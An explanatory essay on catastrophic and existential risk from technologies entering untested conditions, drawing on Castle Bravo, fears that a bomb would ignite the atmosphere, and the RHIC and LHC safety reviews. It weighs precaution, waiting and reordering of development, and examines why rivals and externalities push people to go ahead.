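# Entering domains we do not understand: catastrophic risk from powerful technologies, and the case for slowing or reordering their development

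## What does it mean to enter a domain we do not understand?

An unfamiliar domain is a set of conditions in which no one has tested the relevant knowledge. The first nuclear explosions created such conditions. So would a virus designed from scratch in a laboratory, a layer of dust put into the stratosphere to cool the planet, or a machine that outperformed people at most intellectual work. Inventors and scientists enter unfamiliar domains all the time, usually without disaster. The worry is about the few cases that could end in catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of civilisation, and above all those that carry an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

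The modern form of this worry is about as old as nuclear weapons and has since spread to biology, climate intervention and artificial intelligence (AI). People who share it disagree about how large the danger is and whether anyone could slow down even if they wanted to.

### Inside and outside the tested range

Suppose an engineer hangs loads of between 100 and 1,000 kilograms on a steel cable and finds that it stretches by one millimetre for every 100 kilograms. She can predict with some confidence that it will stretch by 5.5 millimetres under 550 kilograms, a load she never tried. This is interpolation, a prediction for conditions between tested ones. If she applies the same rule to a load of 5,000 kilograms, she is extrapolating. The rule gives 50 millimetres, but the cable may have snapped at 3,000 kilograms. She could not have learned this from her measurements, because a cable that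 breaks at 3,000 kilograms and one that breaks at 30,000 may stretch identically at loads up to 1,000. More tests within that range would make her rule more precise, but she still would not know at what load the cable breaks.

Engineers and physicists extrapolate successfully mostly when they understand the mechanism. Someone who knows why steel yields can estimate the load at which a cable will fail without loading it until it breaks. Unfamiliarity therefore comes in degrees, and the dangerous cases are those in which our understanding of the mechanism has not been tested under the conditions we are about to enter.

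### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A roulette wheel presents risk in this sense, and a house fire nearly does for an insurer with decades of records. A possible war between two nuclear powers presents uncertainty. Everyone can name the outcomes (war or no war), but there is no long record of similar cases from which to calculate the odds.

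Later writers on regulation added a further condition, ignorance, in which people cannot even list the possible outcomes. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants, for example, did not consider that the chemicals might damage the ozone layer.

Under risk, we can calculate an expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …). Under uncertainty, we know the possible losses but not their probabilities. Under ignorance, the sum leaves out some possible losses because we don't know about them, and estimating the others more carefully won't reveal them.

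A person can always assign a subjective probability, even to "something I haven't thought of", and doing so is sometimes useful. But that probability is a degree of belief that has not been checked against any record of similar cases, and the person still has no estimate of how bad the outcome would be.

### Ways into an unfamiliar domain

The most literal way to enter such a domain is to create new physical conditions. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The physicist Michael Nielsen uses this test as his leading example in *Which Future?* (2026). The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two isotopes of lithium, and they had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion while lithium-7 stayed inert. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they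 expected. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people, and the number of deaths it caused is still disputed. In the terms above, this was closer to ignorance than to a bad bet, because the designers had not accounted for one of the reactions.

A domain can also be unfamiliar because it contains something that copies itself. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, centred his argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) on self-replication. He pointed out that a bomb blows up only once, whereas one self-replicating robot or organism can become many. An organism that divides every hour with nothing to stop it will have more than 16 million descendants after a day. The size of an ordinary industrial accident depends heavily on how much explosive or poison was on the site, but with a replicator the amount first released matters much less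 than whether anything outside will stop it. Experiments in a sealed laboratory can only partly show whether anything will.

Joy's most extreme case was "gray goo", an idea he took from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, in which microscopic machines copy themselves until they have consumed the biosphere. He thought the breakthrough needed to build such machines was quite likely within 20 years. It did not come, and gray goo remains speculation. His point about replication still holds, though, because viruses and bacteria already copy themselves, and people who design them do not need such a breakthrough.

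Finally, the speed or scale of a technology's use can take society into a domain it does not understand, even when each single use is well understood. Joy gives the examples of antibiotics, whose overuse bred resistant bacteria, and the insecticide DDT, which bred resistant mosquitoes. Speed is also a problem because defence against a new threat often requires a whole society to coordinate, and Nielsen observes that such responses move at the pace of institutions. He fears that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would uncover new dangers much faster than institutions could absorb them. That fear depends on AI greatly accelerating science, which Nielsen sees very early signs of but does not try to prove will happen.

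### The limits of trial and error

People usually learn about unfamiliar conditions by trying things and fixing what goes wrong, and in some fields this has worked very well. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and several soon broke up in mid-air. The accidents revealed a problem with metal fatigue. Each flight expanded and relaxed the pressurised cabin, small cracks grew, and after enough flights the fuselage could fail. (Nielsen repeated the popular myth that square windows were to blame, then corrected it.) De Havilland strengthened the cabin, the windows and the other openings. By Nielsen's figures, airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold over the last 50 years.

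Markets supply safety well in aviation because a crash is immediate and impossible to overlook, and the manufacturer and the airline pay for it. Nielsen argues that markets supply much less safety when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on third parties, as with air pollution. Even with asbestos, people learned from the harm, slowly and after a great many deaths, because people were still alive to count the dead and change the rules.

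Trial and error cannot work in the same way when a single error is both global and irreversible, because there is no unaffected population left for comparison and no second attempt. It can cope with an error that has only one of these properties. A Comet crash was irreversible for the people on board, but it was local, and other engineers and other aircraft remained. The eruption of Krakatoa in 1883 had global effects, but they were reversible. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann noted that its dust stayed in the stratosphere, reflecting sunlight, for only about three years. He estimated that if it had stayed for fifteen, it might have cooled the world by six degrees.

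Suppose that each step of some kind carries a 1 in 100 chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving 100 such steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In aviation the chance of failure falls over time because people learn from each failure. Here the first failure ends civilisation, so improvement has to come from somewhere else. A run of successes is only weak evidence of how large the risk is. Fifty safe steps in a row would happen 61 per cent of the time if the danger were 1 in 100 per step, and 95 per cent of the time if it were 1 in 1,000.

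Small-scale trials, computer models and studies of near misses are useful but partial substitutes for observing the full-sized event, because someone must still extrapolate from them to that event.

Irreversibility also applies to knowledge. A discovery may be impossible to withdraw once published, even if it harms nobody at first. Joy contrasts ideas, which anyone can copy for free, with uranium and plutonium, which somebody has to mine and refine.

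### Von Neumann and Joy

These themes come together in two essays, written 45 years apart, whose authors saw similar dangers and recommended nearly opposite things.

*Fortune* magazine published John von Neumann's "Can We Survive Technology?" in June 1955, when he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that since the mid-eighteenth century, industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and merging into larger political units. Because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, faster machines had mainly let people do bigger things over a wider area in the same time. The size of the Earth limits that kind of growth, and von Neumann thought the world had nearly reached the limit. He saw signs of this in nuclear war and in the climate. He suggested that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have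 warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and he expected deliberate intervention in the climate to tie nations together more thoroughly than the threat of war had done.

Von Neumann called banning dangerous techniques a "pseudosolution". He thought useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". His example was military secrecy, where efforts to separate classified science from open science worked for perhaps five years. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, because any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. But an authority capable of enforcing it could exist only once nations had largely settled the conflicts that made the ban necessary. He also doubted that industrial civilisation would accept such restraint before the feared disasters had happened. He thought abolishing war would be a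 better solution, but was unsure that people would manage it. The only option he saw left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

Von Neumann thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that climate control would probably arrive on a similar schedule. Neither has happened, though he did warn that most first guesses about technology's social effects are wrong. His case against bans does not depend on those forecasts, but it has other weaknesses. He dismissed a temporary separation of useful and harmful technology because he thought only a lasting one would help, which overlooks what people might do with five extra years. His remedy of small decisions is also hard to reconcile with his diagnosis. Such decisions work well when mistakes stay small, but he was writing about technologies whose effects are large.

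Joy's essay on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics appeared in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. Joy feared that the newer technologies would require little beyond knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. He considered moving humanity off the planet and building defensive shields, but rejected both. He argued that the shields would come too late and would be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

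His precedents were the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and the 1972 and 1993 conventions against biological and chemical weapons. He also insisted on acting early, because a breakthrough in self-replication might come without the warning that a large and difficult final test provides. He judged that the Pugwash conferences on arms control, which scientists founded in 1957, had come roughly 15 years too late.

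Within weeks, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. The best evidence for that charge is in Joy's own essay. He conceded that his three technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, and that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Von Neumann had described the same difficulty in separating harmful techniques from useful ones. Giving up a branch of biology that companies expect to yield cures is a broader sacrifice than giving up a weapons programme. Nielsen points out that gene therapists need to control how a virus evades the immune system, as would somebody designing a pandemic.

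Even if nobody can separate useful knowledge from harmful knowledge, as von Neumann argued, a technology may still be controllable in other ways. Enough about nuclear weapons is public for outsiders to have produced plausible designs, but fissile material, which Nielsen identifies as the bottleneck, remains fairly well guarded. Whether other technologies can be controlled therefore depends largely on whether they have a similar bottleneck, and Joy feared that the new ones would not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized this fear in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens policing or global governance.

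### In what sense the risk is cross-domain

A risk is cross-domain if its pattern recurs across technologies or if it arises from their interaction. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the same challenge in AI, climate change, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces: deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it.

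In his 2026 essay, Nielsen uses the word "dysergy" for discoveries that are only moderately worrying individually but much worse in combination. This could happen with AI models for biology. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained its model Evo 2 on roughly 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so the model is very poor at producing human viruses. But the institute released the model and its training code openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that others could quickly undo the precaution by training the model further on the missing viruses. A review confined to genome data, or to machine learning, could easily miss a danger that comes from combining them.

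The cases share a pattern but differ in other respects, so a policy that suits one technology may be useless for another. For example, a bomb, unlike a virus, needs fissile material. An established organism may never leave, whereas stratospheric dust settles.

There are three broad responses to steps of this kind. Precaution means restraining an activity because it might do serious harm, before anyone has proved that it will. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency, recommends the precautionary principle partly because people's capacity to foresee disasters appears limited. Waiting means putting off an irreversible step in the hope of knowing more later. Reordering, which its advocates call differential technology development, means developing technologies that reduce risk before those that raise it.

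## How well have experts judged experiments without precedent?

Precaution, waiting and reordering all require somebody to judge a danger before anyone has met it. Physicists have left some of the best records of such judgements, because several of their experiments created conditions that, according to some theory, might have caused destruction far beyond the laboratory. Three cases stand out: the fear that a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, the Castle Bravo test, and the safety reviews of two particle colliders. The atmosphere did not burn and the colliders have done no harm, while Bravo went badly wrong. But outcomes alone do not show how well the experts reasoned, because a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

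### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Edward Teller raised this fear at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (2024). An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, but only at enormous temperatures, which a fission bomb would briefly produce. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the bomb project. In Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the worry included the hydrogen in the oceans as well as the nitrogen in the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's view that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance.

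Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion. A nuclear reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates.

To estimate the energy gained, they considered the reaction they feared most, between two nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured how readily it happens, so they assumed that every collision between fast enough nuclei would cause a reaction, and they assigned each reaction a high energy yield. To estimate the energy lost, they calculated how quickly hot electrons would radiate it away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it would escape instead of keeping the air hot.

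The energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature the three physicists considered. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, however, and a little above 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. The physicists found this disquieting, but were reassured by the size of the bomb needed. By their figures, heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would use up well over a thousand tonnes of fissile material, even at perfect efficiency, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. In a fireball that large, light would also carry off extra energy by bouncing off hot electrons, a process called Compton scattering.

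However, they allowed a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously. They called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Their method was good. If they misjudged how readily nitrogen reacts, the true value was very probably lower than the one they used, which would mean the air was safer than they calculated. But choosing a pessimistic value for every uncertain number does not help if the calculation leaves out a process. A danger of that kind would fit the category Bostrom later defined for technologies with hidden catastrophic effects.

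### What went wrong at Castle Bravo?

In November 1952 the Los Alamos laboratory tested its first large thermonuclear device, Mike. The designers expected about 10 megatons, with an outside possibility of 50, and got 10.4. Their forecast for Bravo, which used a new solid fuel and was tested sixteen months later, was much less accurate. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

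Lithium-7 was probably not to blame, although Nielsen and most histories say it was. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reran the problem with modern Los Alamos weapons codes and found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. At their request, colleagues at the rival Livermore laboratory checked with their own codes and got similar results. Outsiders cannot rerun these codes, but agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than an explanation that historians have copied from one another.

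The designers knew very little about lithium-7, which made the old story plausible, but their ignorance seems not to have mattered much. In March 1954, the month of the test, a Los Alamos physicist published an estimate of how readily fast neutrons turn lithium-7 into tritium. His figure, which covered only one of the ways this can happen, was about a seventh of the modern value. By July the laboratory had an estimate close to today's. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the calculations, perhaps in how the designers modelled materials under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

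The designers had also considered a yield of about 15 megatons possible. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) cites a radio message of 18 February 1954, eleven days before the test, in which the designers gave an upper limit of about that size. They did not expect such a yield, but said that safety planning should allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test site, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance based on an even higher figure, which may have saved lives. The range of 4 to 8 megatons is therefore better read as the range of likely yields. Because the designers knew of the higher yield and thought it improbable, Bravo is a weaker example of ignorance than the lithium story suggests.

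The more serious misjudgement concerned fallout. Before Mike, planners evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll because they had no idea where the debris of such a large explosion would land. They found very little of it afterwards, apparently because the cloud had carried it into the upper atmosphere. The planners of the next series concluded that the earlier fears had been unrealistic. Their budgets were also shrinking, and they made it policy to avoid evacuating islanders if possible. Bravo's debris came down much sooner than they expected, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. A crew member on a Japanese fishing boat died.

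Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud almost as high and wide as Bravo's, and every test at Bikini in that series left measurable contamination on Rongelap, one of the inhabited atolls. Both men worked for institutions with a stake in this history, and they relied mostly on official records that the testers kept partly to defend against legal claims. But their argument is unfavourable to the testers. If they are right, a correct yield forecast would not have prevented the harm, because the planners were overconfident after a single earlier success.

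### The safety reviews of the colliders

Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash heavy nuclei together. CERN, near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) mainly to do the same with protons at much higher energies. Both machines pack a great deal of energy into a tiny space, and critics imagined three ways in which this could be fatal:

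- **Black holes.** A collision might create a microscopic black hole that sank into the Earth and swallowed it.
- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough disturbance could then start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing alive behind it.
- **Strangelets.** Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark. A hypothetical form of matter that includes a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A small lump of it, a strangelet, could convert the nuclei it touched until the whole planet had changed.

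In 1999 a reader wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned strangelets as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". Newspapers took up the story, although he had added that a disaster was not plausible. The legal scholar Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), thinks that Wilczek's letter started the public fear of strangelets while trying to calm the fear of black holes.

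Brookhaven asked a small group of physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they judged all three scenarios "firmly excluded" and saw no reason to delay. A strangelet disaster would need several unlikely things to be true together. Strangelets would have to exist, hold together, form in the collider and carry a negative charge. Theory favoured a positive charge, which would make them repel nuclei.

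Advances in string theory soon undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that existing colliders could not make black holes, Johnson reports in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Physicists who took the new ideas seriously expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. By 2001 some were proposing to use colliders to test that prediction. Critics then asked how an untested prediction could guarantee that the test was safe.

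The reviewers also made an argument that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, we should see the damage.

The comparison with cosmic rays is inexact. A cosmic ray strikes something nearly at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may pass through a planet, whereas two collider beams meet head on and their products can be slow enough to stay. Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this problem for strangelets in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets these collisions made, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. From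 the observed number of stellar explosions, they calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. They called the collider safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but admitted that someone could always invent a special hypothesis to escape their argument.

In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a case for the LHC's safety that would hold even if some of its premises were wrong. They argued that several theories predict that microscopic black holes evaporate. If black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the planet's lifetime or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. CERN's *Review of the Safety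 of LHC Collisions* (2008) adopted this conclusion and found no basis for concern.

The physicist Adrian Kent had meanwhile criticized the RHIC reviews for treating a small probability of catastrophe as sufficient reassurance. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied the probabilities by the number of lives at stake. Over ten years, Dar's limit comes to 2 in 100 million, which for a world population of six billion allows an expected loss of up to 120 lives. No laboratory would be allowed to run an experiment expected to kill that many people. Kent argued that consistency with ordinary rules on radiation would require a limit of about 1 in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations. He also wanted the public to help set the standard before the experiment began.

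Kent's figure of 120 deaths was based on Dar's upper limit for the risk from RHIC, so it was not a prediction. The Brookhaven reviewers relied mainly on theory to show that the true risk was far smaller. Kent's criticism is strongest against anyone who offered the cosmic-ray limit as sufficient by itself. He also found that different versions of the papers gave different probabilities. These discrepancies may have been misprints, but they affected the numbers meant to reassure people.

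### Why our own survival is weak evidence

The cosmic-ray argument has a subtler weakness, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. If natural collisions destroyed nearly every planet before anyone evolved to study them, the few people who existed would live on planets that had survived by luck. They would find their planet intact, just as people would in a universe where such collisions were harmless. People therefore cannot tell from their own planet's survival which kind of universe they live in. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect.

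Some people think that survival should count for something. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces fifty expert marksmen and finds that they have all missed. Had they hit him, he would not have been alive to notice, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same logic, our survival may be some evidence that collisions are harmless. How much it counts depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence, and a safety case should avoid relying on them if possible.

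One way to avoid them is to look at things whose destruction we would have survived. The Moon and distant stars are good evidence about strangelets and black holes, since people on Earth could see that one of them had disappeared. They are much worse evidence about vacuum decay, because a bubble that spreads at the speed of light would reach us as soon as any sign of it did, so nobody could see that it had destroyed something elsewhere.

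Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation as evidence of how often such destruction occurs. Suppose two planets take equally long to produce observers, but one forms three billion years later. Its part of space must escape destruction for three billion years longer before observers appear. If destruction comes on average once every 100 million years, the chance of lasting the extra time is e⁻³⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion, so almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. We would then be very unlikely to find ourselves on the Earth, which formed roughly nine billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other rocky planets. If destruction comes on average once every billion years, the chance rises to e⁻³, or about 1 in 20, and the Earth's late formation is no longer so surprising.

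From this they estimated that such catastrophes occur naturally no more than about once per billion years. They combined this rate with the Brookhaven reviewers' comparison of natural and artificial collisions, and concluded that accelerators carried a risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The correction depends on a model of when planets formed and on the reasoning about observers, so it could also be wrong. By then RHIC had been running for five years, and its safety argument had a gap that none of its reviewers had noticed.

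### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, generalised from this kind of failure. When a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, that is the risk if the report's reasoning is sound. The figure cannot include the chance that the reasoning is mistaken, so anyone who wants to know the actual risk has to account for that chance as well.

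Call the disaster X, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the disaster can happen in two ways that do not overlap:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

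Here P(X|A) means the probability of disaster given that the argument is sound, which is the number in the report. Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so it would barely change if the report had put the risk at one in a trillion. At a conference, Mangano once put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). An estimate that small assumes the physics is right, so it is almost no guide to the overall risk for someone who allows even a tiny chance that the physics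 is wrong.

If experts estimate a risk at 30 per cent, unknown errors could mean that the true risk is much lower or much higher. But if they estimate it at one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower, while it could be far higher.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals examined biomedical papers as closely as the top journals do, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though they know that lives depend on it. Long arguments are more likely to contain a mistake because each step can introduce one. Dar's paper on strangelets has about 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least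 one mistake.

Errors can enter at three levels. The arithmetic may be wrong, as when one team's software for a Mars spacecraft used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. The model may leave out something that the underlying theory covers. Or the theory itself may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, and checking his arithmetic could not have revealed the error, because physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity. Ord and colleagues' main example of a faulty model is Castle Bravo, and they attribute the failure to lithium-7. If Bates and Chadwick are right, that explanation is wrong. Bravo remains a serious failure of prediction, but nobody can now say at which level the error occurred.

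The least well-supported number in the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. In the example above, changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total from one in a million to about two in a billion. Retraction rates don't help estimate it, because they show how often arguments are wrong, not how likely disaster is when they are. A bridge can be safe even if the proof of its safety contains a mistake. The cosmic-ray argument did have a flaw, and when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired it, their limit on the risk was lower than Dar's.

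Ord and colleagues still thought that CERN should have done more. If the acceptable limit is 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They found no argument in the safety report that it was. They objected that nobody had tried to estimate this figure, and did not claim that it was higher than 0.15 per cent.

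The best protection against a flawed argument is to have several independent ones. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's work is therefore more reassuring than a single calculation that gives a lower estimate of the risk. Full independence is hard to achieve, however, and their arguments share authors and much of the same physics. So Ord and colleagues also recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that the experiment is dangerous while another group assesses it neutrally.

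### Does this reasoning condemn every experiment?

No one can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Any argument that it is safe has some chance of being wrong, and if the loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it may seem to outweigh every benefit. But there is something wrong with a way of weighing risks that forbids dropping pencils.

Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described specific mechanisms by which running it might cause a disaster, and nobody has done the same for leaving it switched off.

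This answers the case of the pencil, but it depends on what counts as a plausible mechanism. Strangelets qualified because a respected physicist had mentioned them in a magazine. Dar was right that a determined critic can always add assumptions until the evidence no longer applies, and if each new scenario required another review, no experiment would ever start. It seems reasonable to ask that a mechanism follow from a theory that physicists hold for other reasons, and that it be consistent with astronomical observations without a string of special assumptions. Strangelets met the first condition better than the second.

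The literature on existential risk calls this objection "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger gets money from a philosopher by promising an absurdly large reward that has only a tiny chance of arriving. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper that argues for taking even improbable catastrophes seriously, sets the objection aside for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. People dispute those probabilities, but that is an ordinary dispute about evidence. The collider debate was harder in this respect because both sides agreed that the probability was very small.

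Someone may also doubt whether the formula should be used at all. Ord and colleagues accept that their paper could be mistaken, and they calculate what that possibility implies. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the numbers used earlier give a risk of 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million. That is still a hundred times the stated risk. To keep the estimate close to the stated risk, a sceptic would have to be almost certain that the correction is worthless, or argue that the chance of disaster given a flaw is far lower than one in a thousand.

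For most experiments the sceptic can make that second argument easily. A new alloy or a slightly faster aircraft is close to things that people have already tested, and any disaster would be local. For a few experiments, something similar already happens in nature, and the task is to find the differences, as Dar did with the speed of strangelets. The difficult cases are those with a credible mechanism for disaster, no close natural counterpart and a loss that would reach everyone. It would help to know how often such experiments have ended in catastrophe when the experts were wrong, but nobody could have recorded a case that ended the world, so the absence of such cases from the record doesn't tell us how likely they are.

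## Why do people go ahead when the consequences are unknown?

A safety review can prevent a disaster only if somebody would stop after a bad result. The physicists who asked in the 1940s whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere got a reassuring answer, so the American government never had to decide whether to stop. People may take a step they think is dangerous because they fear a rival, or because others will bear most of the harm. When many people could take the step, one optimist among them is sometimes enough for it to happen. These causes often occur together, and a measure that weakens one may not affect the others.

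### Fear of a rival

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that the calculations had instead given a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air and the oceans and end life on Earth, and that physicists needed ten more years of study to learn whether it would. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, would presumably have wanted the whole world to wait those ten years. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project, and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk. Bostrom leaves open what they would have decided, but they might have thought the test worth the risk if it made a Nazi monopoly on the bomb less likely.

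Some invented numbers show how they could have reached that conclusion. Suppose they put the chance that Germany would test a bomb within the ten years at 30 per cent. Whether the air can burn does not depend on who tests the bomb, so a German test would carry the same 1 per cent risk as an American one. Waiting would lower the risk of ignition during that decade from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but the Americans would have to accept a 30 per cent chance of a Nazi monopoly. If they were certain that Germany would go ahead, waiting would not lower the risk at all. A German government with the same fears could reason the same way, and each side might then test a bomb even though it would have preferred that nobody did.

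Bostrom distinguishes this kind of disaster from one caused by bad luck, where the key actors would have gone ahead even if they could have coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. Better physics could prevent a disaster caused by bad luck, but it would help much less when two governments already know the odds and are afraid of each other.

The fear of a rival may also be mistaken, and a project started because of it can continue after the rival is defeated. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell no one, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues,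 which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Most of his colleagues stayed. Many had justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, but they carried on after Germany's defeat, while the war with Japan continued.

Reliable information about a rival would weaken this reason for going ahead if the rival is further behind than people fear, but it could make matters worse if the rival is close. An agreement to wait would help if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Better relations would also help. Bostrom remarks that a dangerous military technology would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. One side's caution achieves little if less cautious actors soon get the same technology.

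### Who gains and who bears the risk

In Bostrom's example, the American government would have imposed a risk on everyone else. He calls this a risk externality. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and roughly 140 million of them were American. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 23 million lives, including 1.4 million Americans. A government that counted only its own citizens would have ignored 94 per cent of the expected deaths. Argentines would have run the same risk as Americans, with no say in the decision and much less to gain from it.

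Peacetime technologies often have a similar imbalance. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to come soon and go to identifiable people who expect them, while the harms tend to come later and fall on the public, often as a surprise.

A small private gain can be enough. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a small share of their annual income, but would devastate civilisation if half the world's population did it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent could plausibly tempt that many people. This is a guess, though the history of greenhouse gas emissions makes it easy to believe.

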